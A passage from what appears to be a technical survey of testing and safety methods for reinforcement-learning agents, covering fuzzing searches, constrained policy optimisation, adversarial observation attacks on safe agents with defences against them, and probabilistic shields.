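Two hours of random sampling had produced one crash for the first car. Pang and colleagues made sure that every crash was avoidable, although a driving crash can count as avoidable just because the car could have stayed parked. The check for unfamiliar sequences mattered most in long searches. On ACAS Xu, the search without this check found almost nothing new after four hours because it ran out of starting states that lowered the reward, while the search with it found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours.

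They then retrained the ACAS Xu networks on the crashes, with the correct actions labelled by hand, and ran the whole search again. The new search found 29 crashes, down from 139, while the average reward from 3,000 random starts barely changed. A fresh search is better evidence of improvement than a replay of the old failures, but it does not rule out failures in places that MDPFuzz tends to overlook.

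### Other ways to recognise something new

Later methods keep the basic loop but define novelty differently. CureFuzz uses two neural networks. One has fixed weights and converts each state into a set of numbers, and the other is trained on the states the search has visited to predict those numbers. Its predictions are good for familiar states and bad for unfamiliar ones, so its error serves as a "curiosity" signal. CureFuzz chooses seeds by their novelty and their potential to cause crashes. In an experiment in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), removing the signal reduced the number of crashes found in every task and at every stage of the search.

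SeqDivFuzz is designed to save time by stopping runs that resemble earlier ones. Kang, You and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the method uses a network trained to judge similarity to compare the run in progress with a sample of earlier runs. If enough comparisons indicate a close match, it stops the run and moves on to another seed. This helps if runs that begin alike also end alike, but if a car drives normally for a minute and then misjudges a junction, the method may stop the run before the mistake.

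Quality-diversity search sorts tests by the agent's behaviour instead of their starting conditions. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* applies two versions of it. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one of them, MAP-Elites, as keeping the best example of each behaviour, where "best" for a tester means worst for the agent. Suppose the agent parks a car, and the tester describes each run by the car's top speed and the length of its route. These two numbers define a grid, and each cell of the grid holds only the run with the lowest reward so far:

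1. Pick a stored test at random and mutate it.
2. Run the agent and find the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. Store the new test if the cell is empty or if the new reward is lower than the stored one.

A bad crash at high speed therefore can't displace a mild problem at low speed, so the search can keep looking for worse failures at low speed. The other version, Novelty Search, favours tests whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier tests. In three tasks, quality-diversity search found more faults, and more varied ones. However, someone must first choose which aspects of behaviour to measure, and a poor choice can put very different failures in the same cell.

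Another approach replaces mutation with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. Kang and colleagues describe a version that first learns what normal tests look like, then is trained further with rewards for tests that end in unusual states. The model could propose complex scenes that small mutations would take a long time to reach, but it can be hard to train. When Lin and colleagues used the method, training failed to converge and the model proposed starting conditions outside the permitted range. They moved these to the nearest permitted values, so the tests clustered at the edges of the range.

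### Searching over whole episodes

All these methods alter the start and let the episode run its course. STARLA, by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recombines parts of recorded episodes. It is a genetic algorithm that favours episodes with three properties:

- **Low reward.** Poor performance often accompanies danger.
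- **A high predicted chance of failure.** A classifier learns from past episodes which combinations of states tend to occur in failures.
- **Low certainty.** The agent only narrowly preferred its chosen actions to the alternatives, so a small change could tip it into a different choice.

The classifier is there because an agent can earn a high reward despite a fault. Zolfagharian and colleagues give the example of a car that earns more reward by ignoring stop signs and arriving sooner.

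To combine two episodes, STARLA cuts each at a point where the agent was in a similar state, and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. It compares states by the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the total reward that each action will bring. Two states match if, for every action, dividing the Q-value by a constant d and rounding up gives the same number. The choice of d affects the classifier's accuracy. In CartPole, accuracy was 63% with d = 0.005, which gave 195,073 groups of matching states. It rose to 97% with d = 1, which gave 1,035 groups, but fell to 77% with d = 100, which gave only four.

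A spliced episode may be impossible to reproduce, so Zolfagharian and colleagues replay the final candidates. If the agent chooses a different action from the recorded one, they show it the recorded state instead of the true one and check whether it then chooses the recorded action. The two states were usually very similar, but some of the failures may depend on slightly inaccurate observations.

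The table compares STARLA with random testing at the same number of executed episodes. The counts include the random episodes that STARLA needs to get started.

| Task | Failures, random testing | Failures, STARLA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2,291 | 2,861 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | 591 | 657 | 11% |

Under random testing, these agents failed in about a third of CartPole episodes and 13% of episodes in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. The results therefore give little indication of how well STARLA would work on an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes, which would give the classifier few failures to learn from.

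Zolfagharian and colleagues also used the failures STARLA found to explain what went wrong. They trained decision trees to separate failed episodes from successful ones, with about 99% precision in CartPole. One rule described a cart near the right-hand end of its track with the pole leaning far to the right, so that the agent could catch the pole only by driving off the end. The agent probably could not recover by then, so a developer would have to look for the mistake earlier in the episode.

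### When reward is no guide

Most of these searches rely on reward to indicate that a failure is near. Lin and colleagues show that reward can be useless for this in CartPole. An episode passes if it lasts 500 steps, and each step earns one point, so every passing episode earns exactly 500 points, whether the pole hardly moved or the cart stopped just short of the end of its track.

This disables two of MDPFuzz's three sources of guidance. No passing start can earn less than its parent, so the reward rule never adds anything to the pool. The sensitivity score is zero for any seed that passes both before and after a small change. Only the preference for unfamiliar sequences remains, and those sequences aren't necessarily dangerous.

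Low reward can also be a poor guide to failure. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to touch down on a pad, Lin and colleagues found low rewards among safe landings in the middle of the range of starting conditions, far from the crashes. A search for low reward would spend much of its time there. Reward is a better guide in Mountain Car, where the agent loses a point per step and fails if it takes more than 200 steps. A slow success is therefore a near miss, and the failures lie in the middle of a region of low reward.

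Prior Random Testing, which Lin and colleagues propose, ignores reward and spreads its tests evenly over the possible starting conditions. The reasoning is that failures tend to cluster, so after a series of passes the best place to look is far from the tests that passed. The method begins with the conditions that a person would expect to be hardest, which in CartPole are the most extreme positions, speeds and angles.

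Suppose a starting condition can range from 0 to 1, and the tests so far used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The method tries 1 next because it is 0.3 from the nearest test, farther than any other value. It then tries 0.5, which is 0.2 from the nearest test. Even spacing therefore favours the edges of the range early on, which suits CartPole. In Mountain Car the hardest start is in the middle, at the bottom of the valley with no speed, so Lin and colleagues apply a formula that swaps the middle of the range with its edges.

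With several conditions, finding the point farthest from all earlier tests becomes too slow. The method therefore sets one condition at a time:

1. Find the condition with the widest gap and choose a value in that gap, usually near the farthest point.
2. Keep only the earlier tests with a similar value of that condition.
3. Repeat with the remaining conditions until the new test is complete.

This method needs no training and no test results. Lin and colleagues report that when reward was uninformative or misleading, it found a first failure sooner on average than the reward-guided methods.

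The method depends on a person's guess about what makes a task hard. To check such guesses, Lin and colleagues mapped the failures of agents trained by eight algorithms on CartPole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, using up to 100,000 tests per agent. Many failures formed solid blocks in the expected regions, whichever algorithm had trained the agent. Others were isolated points elsewhere, which only the evenly spread tests could find. In Mountain Car, the main test agent's failures lay around position −0.3 instead of the guessed −0.5.

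Spacing tests evenly becomes impractical as the number of conditions grows. The humanoid's starting pose has 47 conditions, and trying two values of each would take about 140 trillion tests. On the humanoid, the method's advantage over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search was not statistically significant.

### Many failures or many kinds of failure

A search can report thousands of failures that stem from the same fault. Kang and colleagues, for example, count two crashes as different if either the start or the trajectory differs, so the same crash counts again if the car starts in a slightly different position. A developer who fixes that fault may clear the whole list without learning anything about the agent's other weaknesses.

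Methods that pursue low reward are prone to searching near failures they have already found. Lin and colleagues saw that once quality-diversity search had found a failure, it concentrated on mutating that failure. In CartPole it found many failures but missed a group in which the cart started at the far left with almost no speed, and they judged that more tests of the same kind would be unlikely to find them. The search missed this group because it sought variety in behaviour, while its tests still came from a small part of the range of starting states.

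Researchers usually count kinds of failure by using software to group similar trajectories. Kang and colleagues inspected some of the groups for a two-legged walker. In one, the robot moved slowly on an unstable footing and fell forwards. In another, it lost control of its posture, failed to regain support and fell backwards. They also found that the starting conditions that led to crashes hardly overlapped between search methods, which is a reason to use more than one method.

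Corso and colleagues had dealt with repetition by rewarding their adversary for unusual failures. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, added a similar goal to Indago, the tool that uses records of an agent's training to predict where it will fail. Their version, INDAGO-Nexus, gives each candidate test two scores, the predicted chance of failure and the distance from the tests already selected:

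1. Start with situations in which the agent failed during training.
2. Combine and mutate them, and keep the candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores.
3. When the candidates stop improving, select one that offers a good compromise between the scores.
4. Start again, now measuring distance from the enlarged selection.
5. Run the agent on the selected tests only at the end.

The table gives medians over 50 runs. The last column shows how much sooner INDAGO-Nexus found its first failure.

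| Task | Kinds of failure, Indago | Kinds of failure, INDAGO-Nexus | Reduction in time to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 5 | 7 | 18% |
| Walking | 1 | 1 | 36% |
| Driving | 3 | 5.5 | 67% |

In parking, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures in total (10 compared with 14.5) but more kinds of failure, which is a good trade-off for a developer looking for faults. The number of kinds found in driving varied widely, with an interquartile range of six.

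In parking, when Bartlett and colleagues changed step 3 to select the candidate with the highest predicted chance of failure instead of a compromise, the number of kinds of failure found fell from 7 to 3 or 4. They generally recommend the compromise, but in driving it found 5 or 5.5 kinds, while selecting the highest predicted chance found 6.

The savings in time may have little to do with variety. Indago's time to its first failure varied by less than 0.1% between the quartiles in each task, which suggests that a fixed search budget determined it. INDAGO-Nexus, by contrast, ends a search early when progress stops. Bartlett and colleagues also ran some of the driving experiments on a second, considerably faster machine, so the 67% figure is hard to interpret.

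The number of kinds of failure also needs some caution, because a group of similar trajectories is not necessarily a single fault. Bartlett and colleagues grouped the parking failures by the car's position over time, but the starting point and the target space changed from test to test. If the agent always turns in too sharply, it will leave a different track in each corner of the car park, so the same mistake may count as several kinds of failure.

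## Agents trained under a safety constraint

The searches described so far look for failures in an agent that has finished training. Developers can also try to prevent failures during training by limiting how much unsafe behaviour the agent may show. The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost signal alongside the reward. The agent maximises its reward, but only among policies whose expected cost stays within a limit.

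With a single reward signal, it is hard to choose the right penalty for a crash, because the developer would have to know in advance how training will trade speed against crashes. The driving agent in the first section crashed more often because its penalty was too small. With a separate cost, the developer sets the tolerable amount of danger, and the training algorithm sets the penalty.

### Reward, cost and the limit

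Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition. A cost function C assigns a number to each transition, just as the reward function does. The expected discounted cost of a policy π is

J_C(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)],

where γ is the factor by which later costs count for less. If J(π) is the expected return and d is the limit, the problem is to

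maximise J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

In the ledge example, suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. Without discounting, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. If the limit is 0.01 and episodes start in cell 2, the careful policy meets it, with a failure probability of 0.12%, while the faulty policy slightly exceeds it, at 1.1%. If episodes start in cell 4, the careful policy also exceeds the limit, at 11%, so whether a policy complies depends on where its episodes start.

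Most algorithms for this problem use a Lagrange multiplier λ, which is a penalty per unit of cost that changes during training. They solve

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its average reward and cost.
2. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Raise λ if the average cost was above d, and lower it (but never below zero) if the cost was below d.

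If the limit is 25, the measured cost is 40 and the step size is 0.01, λ rises by 0.15. It keeps rising until the penalty for unsafe behaviour outweighs the reward from it. Because λ rises only after a violation, the agent can exceed the limit many times before then.

Achiam and colleagues wanted every intermediate policy to comply, at least approximately. Their algorithm uses data from the current policy to estimate how a change would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward, provided that the estimated cost stays within d and the new policy's action probabilities stay close to the old ones. The second condition matters because the estimates are reliable only near the current policy. They proved that the new policy's cost is at most

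d + √(2δ) · γm / (1 − γ)²,

where δ limits the size of the update and m is the most that one action chosen by the new policy, instead of the old one, could change the expected future cost in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is 1,400 times m, so the bound is compatible with large violations. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, add that it ignores errors in the estimates.

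*CSPO* (2026) describes a 2025 successor called C-TRPO, which builds the constraint into the measure of distance between policies. C-TRPO therefore updates the policy more cautiously near the limit, and if the policy has already exceeded the limit, it reduces the policy's cost before doing anything else.

### What an average can hide

If the limit on average cost per episode is 25, an agent that incurs a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest satisfies the constraint, because its average is 10. Few people would call this agent safe if a cost of 1,000 represented a fatal crash.

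Training may miss rare unsafe episodes. If 1% of episodes are unsafe, a batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The measured cost is then zero, so the algorithm lowers λ, the weight on the safety penalty.

Stricter limits apply to the bad episodes rather than the average. The table shows several of these limits applied to this agent. Depending on the limit, 5% is either the share of episodes permitted to be bad or the share of worst episodes considered.

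| Type of limit | Requirement | This agent | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Average cost of at most 25 | 10 | Yes |
| Value at risk | At most 5% of episodes cost more than 25 | 1% | Yes |
| Conditional value at risk | The worst 5% of episodes average at most 25 | 200 | No |
| Almost sure | No episode costs more than 25, with probability 1 | Some cost 1,000 | No |

Value at risk doesn't measure how severe the bad episodes are, so this agent passes. It would fail if the permitted share were 0.5%, but a share that small is hard to enforce because the estimate depends on a handful of episodes. Tangri and Calliess show that the estimate becomes unstable. Estimates of conditional value at risk have the same weakness.

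Tangri and Calliess therefore use Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount if its variance is known. If μ is the mean cost, σ its standard deviation and q the permitted share of episodes above d, it is enough to require that μ ≤ d and

(1/q − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)².

For an agent that averages 10, with q = 5%, the standard deviation must be at most 3.4. The agent in the table has a standard deviation of 99. Every policy that passes this test also satisfies the limit on conditional value at risk, and therefore the limit on value at risk. But the test also rejects some policies that are safe enough. In three test environments, the method was the only one that reliably kept to the value-at-risk limit during training.

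An estimate based on the mean and variance is steadier because it uses every episode in the batch, but it can't reflect a crash that the batch doesn't contain. In the 37% of batches without a bad episode, the mean and variance are both zero, so the agent passes even this test.

*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) applies its constraints to individual states and aims to satisfy them with high probability instead of on average. Approximation errors can still produce an update that breaks the constraints, so the algorithm checks each update and shortens it if necessary.

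### Staying safe from every possible start

An almost-sure constraint can also be impossible to satisfy, since even the careful robot on the ledge sometimes falls. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) handles this by looking for the largest set of starting conditions from which some policy can avoid the unsafe states forever. It drops the task reward and assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

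The paper's example is a car that must stay safe in all weather. If training samples the weather evenly, the agent learns to handle snowstorms more slowly than sunny days, because snow is harder. If an adversary always picks the worst conditions, it can choose a storm and a speed at which no driver could keep control. Every policy then gets the same score, and the agent learns nothing that would help in milder weather.

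So and colleagues train a classifier to predict which starting conditions an agent can survive. One success proves that a start is survivable, but a failure may only mean that the current policy is poor, so they give known successes extra weight. The agent then trains on a mix of ordinary starts, starts it has not yet survived, and starts it once survived but now handles badly. The resulting policies were safe in over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than policies from the best earlier method.

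### Attacking an agent that complies

When an agent is trained under a safety constraint, the cost function defines what an adversarial search should count as a violation, and the search tests whether the agent still complies in conditions that never occurred in training. A cost separate from the reward also helps where reward is a poor guide to danger, as it was for fuzzing in CartPole. But the search will miss any danger the cost function leaves out. For example, if the cost counts only the steps a robot spends outside a permitted strip, the search won't count tipping over inside the strip as a violation.

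*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tests whether an agent still satisfies its safety constraint when its observations contain small errors. As in the work of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary may replace the true state s with any state in a set B(s) of nearby ones.

A policy is "tempting" if it earns more reward than the best policy that stays within the cost limit. Every tempting policy must break the limit, because no compliant policy can earn more than the best compliant one. If tempting policies exist, the best compliant policy provably reaches the limit.

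The proof mixes two policies. Suppose a cautious policy earns 100 at no cost, and a reckless one earns 200 at a cost of 1,000. If expected cost is limited to 25, an agent can pick the reckless policy at random in 2.5% of episodes. Its expected cost is then 25 and its expected reward is 102.5, so it earns more than the cautious policy and still complies. Any policy whose expected cost is below the limit can gain reward in this way. An expected-cost limit can therefore favour an agent with rare, very costly episodes.

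Liu and colleagues designed two attacks. Both use learned estimates of the future cost and future reward if the agent takes action a in the true state s. The cost estimate, Q_C(s, a), is known as a safety critic, and the reward estimate is written Q_R(s, a).

- The **maximum-cost attack** shows the agent the state ŝ in B(s) that maximises the average of Q_C(s, a) over the actions the agent would take on seeing ŝ.
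- The **maximum-reward attack** does the same with Q_R(s, a).

An attacker can make an agent break its safety limit by helping it earn more reward. If the attack lifts the reward above that of the best compliant policy, the agent is by definition following a tempting policy, and so it breaks the limit. Such an attack is also hard to notice, because operators can easily monitor speed and progress but may not see safety violations until something goes wrong. For example, a car that arrives early usually doesn't prompt an investigation, as a late one would.

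### Costs before and after the attacks

Liu and colleagues trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" on two tasks. In the run task, the robot earned reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurred a cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In the circle task, it earned reward for following a circle that extended beyond the permitted area and incurred a cost for leaving that area. The cost limit was 5 per episode. The table gives average costs over five training runs with 50 test episodes each. The last column shows how the maximum-reward attack changed the reward.

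| Task | No attack | Random errors | Maximum-cost attack | Maximum-reward attack | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.2 | 17 | 184 | 184 | +11% |
| Drone, run | 0 | 21 | 79 | 79 | +4% |
| Ant, run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 66 | 121 | +2% |
| Car, circle | 1.3 | 30 | 39 | 89 | −34% |
| Drone, circle | 4.6 | 14 | 24 | 20 | −83% |
| Ant, circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67 | 81 | +24% |

Every agent met its safety constraint when it wasn't attacked, but none did under either attack. The maximum-reward attack was hard to notice in four of the six tasks. In the other two, the reward fell so far that an operator would probably have noticed the attack.

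Four of the agents also exceeded the limit under random errors of the same maximum size as the adversary's.

The theorem about the best compliant policy only partly explains these results, since most of the trained agents had costs well below their limit of 5. A more likely reason is that the cost jumps from zero to one at the speed limit or the boundary. A car can drive just below the speed limit without incurring any cost, and a small error then pushes it over at almost every step. In the run task, the attacks caused a cost of 184 for the car in episodes of 200 steps.

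Attacks designed for ordinary agents can miss this weakness. When Liu and colleagues tried to minimise the reward in four of the tasks, the cost never rose above its normal level, because a robot that makes less progress is also less likely to speed or leave the permitted area. A tester who used only this attack would have declared all four agents safe. The attack that pushes the agent's action as far as possible from its normal choice was also weaker than the new attacks in most tasks, but on the drone's circle task it caused a cost of 42, more than either of them.

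### Training under attack

The defence is to train the agent under attack. The attack corrupts the observations in every training episode, and the Lagrangian method keeps the cost of those episodes within the limit. Liu and colleagues gradually increased the error the attack could introduce, because a strong attack at the start can prevent the agent from learning the task.

The table gives the higher of the costs under the two attacks. The last column shows the reward lost in normal conditions by the agent trained against the maximum-reward attack.

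| Task | Ordinary constrained training | Trained against maximum cost | Trained against maximum reward | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 184 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone, run | 79 | 13 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant, run | 121 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circle | 89 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone, circle | 24 | 11 | 6.8 | 49% |
| Ant, circle | 81 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 34% |

Constraint costs fell in every task. Agents trained against the maximum-reward attack met the safety constraint under both attacks in three tasks and came close in the others. Liu and colleagues found similar weaknesses in agents trained with three other constrained algorithms. They tested the defence on one of these, and it worked there too.

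In theory, the maximum-cost attack finds the most harmful permitted errors, so an agent that complies with the safety constraint under this attack complies under all permitted errors. In practice, the attack only approximates that worst case. In three tasks, the maximum-reward attack caused clearly higher costs than the maximum-cost attack, so the maximum-cost attack had not found the true maximum.

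They also tried the approach of Zhang and colleagues, which trains the agent to react less to small changes in its observations. Their theory suggests that this should help. Falsifying a single observation can raise the expected cost by at most

2LεC · (p + γ/(1 − γ)),

where L measures how sharply the agent's action probabilities change with its observations, ε is the largest permitted error, C is the highest cost of a single step, and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. A less reactive agent has a smaller L. (Liu and colleagues also conclude from p that agents should keep their distance from unsafe states. With their γ of 0.995, though, the other term in the brackets is 199 and p is at most 1, so distance hardly affects the bound.)

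In practice this defence did poorly. On the ant's run task, the cost under the maximum-reward attack was still 123. When the defence was combined with the maximum-reward attack, the agents learned almost nothing in three of the six tasks. According to the paper, this is because the attack finds observations that lead to more rewarding actions, and the defence then trains the agent to respond to them as it does in less rewarding situations.

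### Newer attacks on the same defences

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested a new attack on the agents that Liu and colleagues released. The attack works from recordings of safe behaviour and needs no access to the agent's network. The table shows the average cost per episode. The last row is the less reactive agent, which was trained with the maximum-cost attack.

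| Training | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 97 | 43 | 66 |
| Against the maximum-reward attack | 67 | 29 | 210 |
| Against the maximum-cost attack | 65 | 43 | 108 |
| To react less to changes | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0 |

Training under attack helped a little on the car's circle task, but on the drone's run task, agents trained this way did worse than undefended agents. The less reactive agents did far better, but their reward on the run task was 553, compared with 1,137 for the undefended agent. Fan and colleagues tested only one trained agent per entry. They also allowed errors of 0.1, two to four times what Liu and colleagues report for training, which may account for some of the disagreement.

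*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers errors that build up over time. Each error may differ only slightly from the one before, but the permitted difference grows, so the agent can drift far off course. The paper's defence limits an estimate of the worst-case cost instead of the expected cost. The estimate assumes that at each step the agent will take the most costly action that any permitted false observation could induce, so there is no need to train an attacker for the cost constraint.

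On the circle task, a simulated ball trained against the maximum-cost attack had a cost of 8.6 under that attack and 25 under the linked errors. With the new defence, the cost was 3.8 under the linked errors and 16 under the maximum-cost attack. The new defence did worse than the older one against the maximum-cost attack in all four tasks. Each defence was strongest against the type of attack it was designed for, much as the retrained humanoid runner beat its old opponent and lost to a new one.

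*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) extends the idea from faulty observations to other agents. It requires the agent to stay within its limit no matter what a second, hostile agent does to their shared environment.

### The price of robustness

Defending agents this way may sacrifice too much reward. An agent that allows for the most harmful possible sensor error at every step has to drive slowly and stay far from every boundary, even though real sensors seldom fail that way. In the table above, Liu and colleagues' defended agents lost between 11% and 49% of their reward.

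The paper's results suggest that when nobody is attacking the agent on purpose, training with random errors instead of an adversary is an option that sacrifices less reward. In the four tasks where random errors had pushed ordinary agents over the limit, this training brought the cost back below 5 in three and halved it in the fourth, while reducing the reward by at most 4%. It gave almost no protection against a deliberate attack in the car's run task, where the cost stayed at 184. How much reward is worth giving up therefore depends on which errors a developer expects.

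A simple safety margin can also greatly reduce the cost incurred under attack. Fan and colleagues tested cars trained with a different constrained algorithm. These cars happened to drive more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less reward. Under attack, they incurred no cost with errors of up to 0.1. With errors of 0.2, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

### When the policy changes

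A constraint met during training applies only to the policy that training produced. If a developer later adapts the agent to a new task, the updates can make it unsafe on the original one. *SafeAdapt* calculates a range for each parameter of the neural network, such that every policy within those ranges chooses only safe actions on the original task. Whenever an update moves a parameter outside its range, the method moves it back to the nearest value in the range.

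In two grid-world games, agents adapted in this way stayed safe on the original task, while agents trained with a common method that only discourages large parameter changes forgot some of their safe behaviour. The guarantee requires a complete list of the actions that could lead directly to an unsafe state, which is feasible for a small grid but much harder for a car.

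## Shields, and shields built from a trained adversary

A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs, whereas a safety constraint shapes the policy only during training. The same shield keeps working after the developer retrains the agent for a new task, as long as the environment and the safety rule stay the same. But the shield relies on a model of the environment or a learned estimate to identify unsafe actions, and either can be wrong.

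### Computing a shield from a model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a safety rule, written in temporal logic, and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of whatever the environment might do that matters for the rule. They treat the task as a game in which the environment may respond to each action with any move that the abstraction allows. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to find the dangerous states of such a game:

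1. List the unsafe states.
2. Add every state in which the environment can force a move to a listed state, whatever the agent does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The shield allows an action only if no possible response leads to a listed state.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before the valve may close again. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain away while the valve is shut. The shield doesn't take energy use into account, and between these levels the agent is free to learn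 which settings save energy.

This kind of shield guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, but it treats unlikely events the same as likely ones. On the ledge from the first section, a run of slips can carry the robot from any firm cell onto the gravel, so every firm cell counts as dangerous and no shield can guarantee that the robot will never fall.

### Before or after the agent chooses

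A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions, while a post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns.

Post-shielding can teach the agent to keep requesting unsafe actions. Suppose the agent chooses to open the valve, the shield keeps it shut, and a good reward follows. If the algorithm credits the reward to opening the valve, the agent learns to request that action again. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends learning from the action that the environment executed. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider penalising the blocked action, but point out that the final policy may still include unsafe actions. Under either reward scheme, the shield has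 to stay in place after training.

### Shields that accept some risk

Where perfect safety is impossible, a probabilistic shield blocks only actions whose risk is too high. The risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the agent takes it now and then acts as safely as possible. A program called a model checker uses a model to calculate this risk exactly for every state and action.

Suppose the robot on the ledge has a third option, a dash, which moves it two cells inward with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes it slip one cell outward. From cell 3, a dash takes the robot either to the door or to cell 4. The careful policy falls 11% of the time from cell 4, so the risk of dashing from cell 3 is 0.2 × 11%, or 2.2%. The table gives the risk of each action in cells 3 and 4.

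| Action | Risk in cell 3 | Risk in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Step inward | 1.2% | 11% |
| Dash inward | 2.2% | 20% |
| Step outward | 11% | 100% |

With an absolute threshold of 5%, the shield allows the inward step and the dash in cell 3. In cell 4 no action meets the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback, usually the least risky action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) uses a relative threshold instead. Its shield allows an action if δ times the action's risk is no greater than the lowest risk available in that state. At δ = 1 only the safest action remains, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, so the robot may step inward or dash in both cells. A relative threshold never leaves the agent without an action, but it allows the most risk where every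 option is dangerous. For example, the safest action in cell 4 has a risk above 10%, so with δ = 0.1 the robot may step outward there, even though it is certain to fall.

Both thresholds also assume that the agent will act safely after the current action, which it may not do. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues give an example in which the agent chooses four times between an action with a 10% risk of failure and one with no risk. The rule permits a total risk of 10%. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always choose the safe one from then on. An agent that takes the risk all four times fails with probability 34%.

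For an extreme case on the ledge, suppose a faulty policy always tries to step outward, and a shield with a 5% threshold substitutes the safest action whenever it intervenes. The shield allows the outward step in cell 2, where the risk is only 1.2%, but makes the robot step inward in cells 3 and 4. The robot therefore never reaches the door. It moves back and forth until two slips in a row put it on the gravel, after about 200 steps on average. Jansen and colleagues mention a stricter kind of shield, which assumes that the agent will make the worst choices later. This truly limits the risk, but it can leave the agent with no permitted action.

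Probabilistic shields usually look only a fixed number of steps ahead, partly because even a tiny risk per step makes failure almost certain over unlimited time. Jansen and colleagues used a ten-step limit in Pac-Man. With one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the agent won no games with or without the shield. Ten steps were too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player, although the shielded agent still scored more points than the unshielded one.

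A stricter shield isn't always better for learning. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package in a side wind, with a limit of 0%, 3% or 5% on the risk over the next 20 steps. The drone crashed less under the lower limits, but it learned faster and earned more reward with a limit of 3% or 5% than with a limit of zero or no shield. The zero limit forced it to fly all the way round the buildings.

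### What the guarantee rests on

A shield's guarantee depends on three assumptions, and the water tank shows what happens if each one fails.

- The model includes everything the environment can do. If the inflow can reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can make the tank overflow. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues counts the game as won once the environment does something outside the abstraction, so from then on the shield promises nothing.
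- The rule covers every danger. A rule about the water level does not stop the heater from overheating.
- The observations are correct. If the gauge reads 5 litres too low, the shield will let the agent open the valve at a true level of 98 litres.

The third assumption may be the hardest to meet in a car or a robot. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the agent out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the object ahead.

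An adversarial search can test all three assumptions if it treats the agent and its shield as a single system. It can try disturbances outside the modelled range, count harms that the rule omits, and feed the shield false observations, none of which a proof about the shield covers.

Writing the model is also hard work. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, introduce Tempestpy, a library that connects a model checker to the standard Python interface for training agents. A developer supplies a model, a safety property and a risk threshold, and can then create a shield and attach it to the agent in a few lines of code. The developer usually also has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, and an error in this function would make the shield check the wrong state. A companion library generates the models for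 a set of small grid worlds and removes the need for this function there.

In one of these worlds, the agent has to cross slippery tiles beside lava. Shields with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% allowed few violations during training, while an agent without a shield earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava. So far, the library works only for small problems, because the model checker has to list every state individually. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace this list with a more compact representation.

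### Taking the shield away

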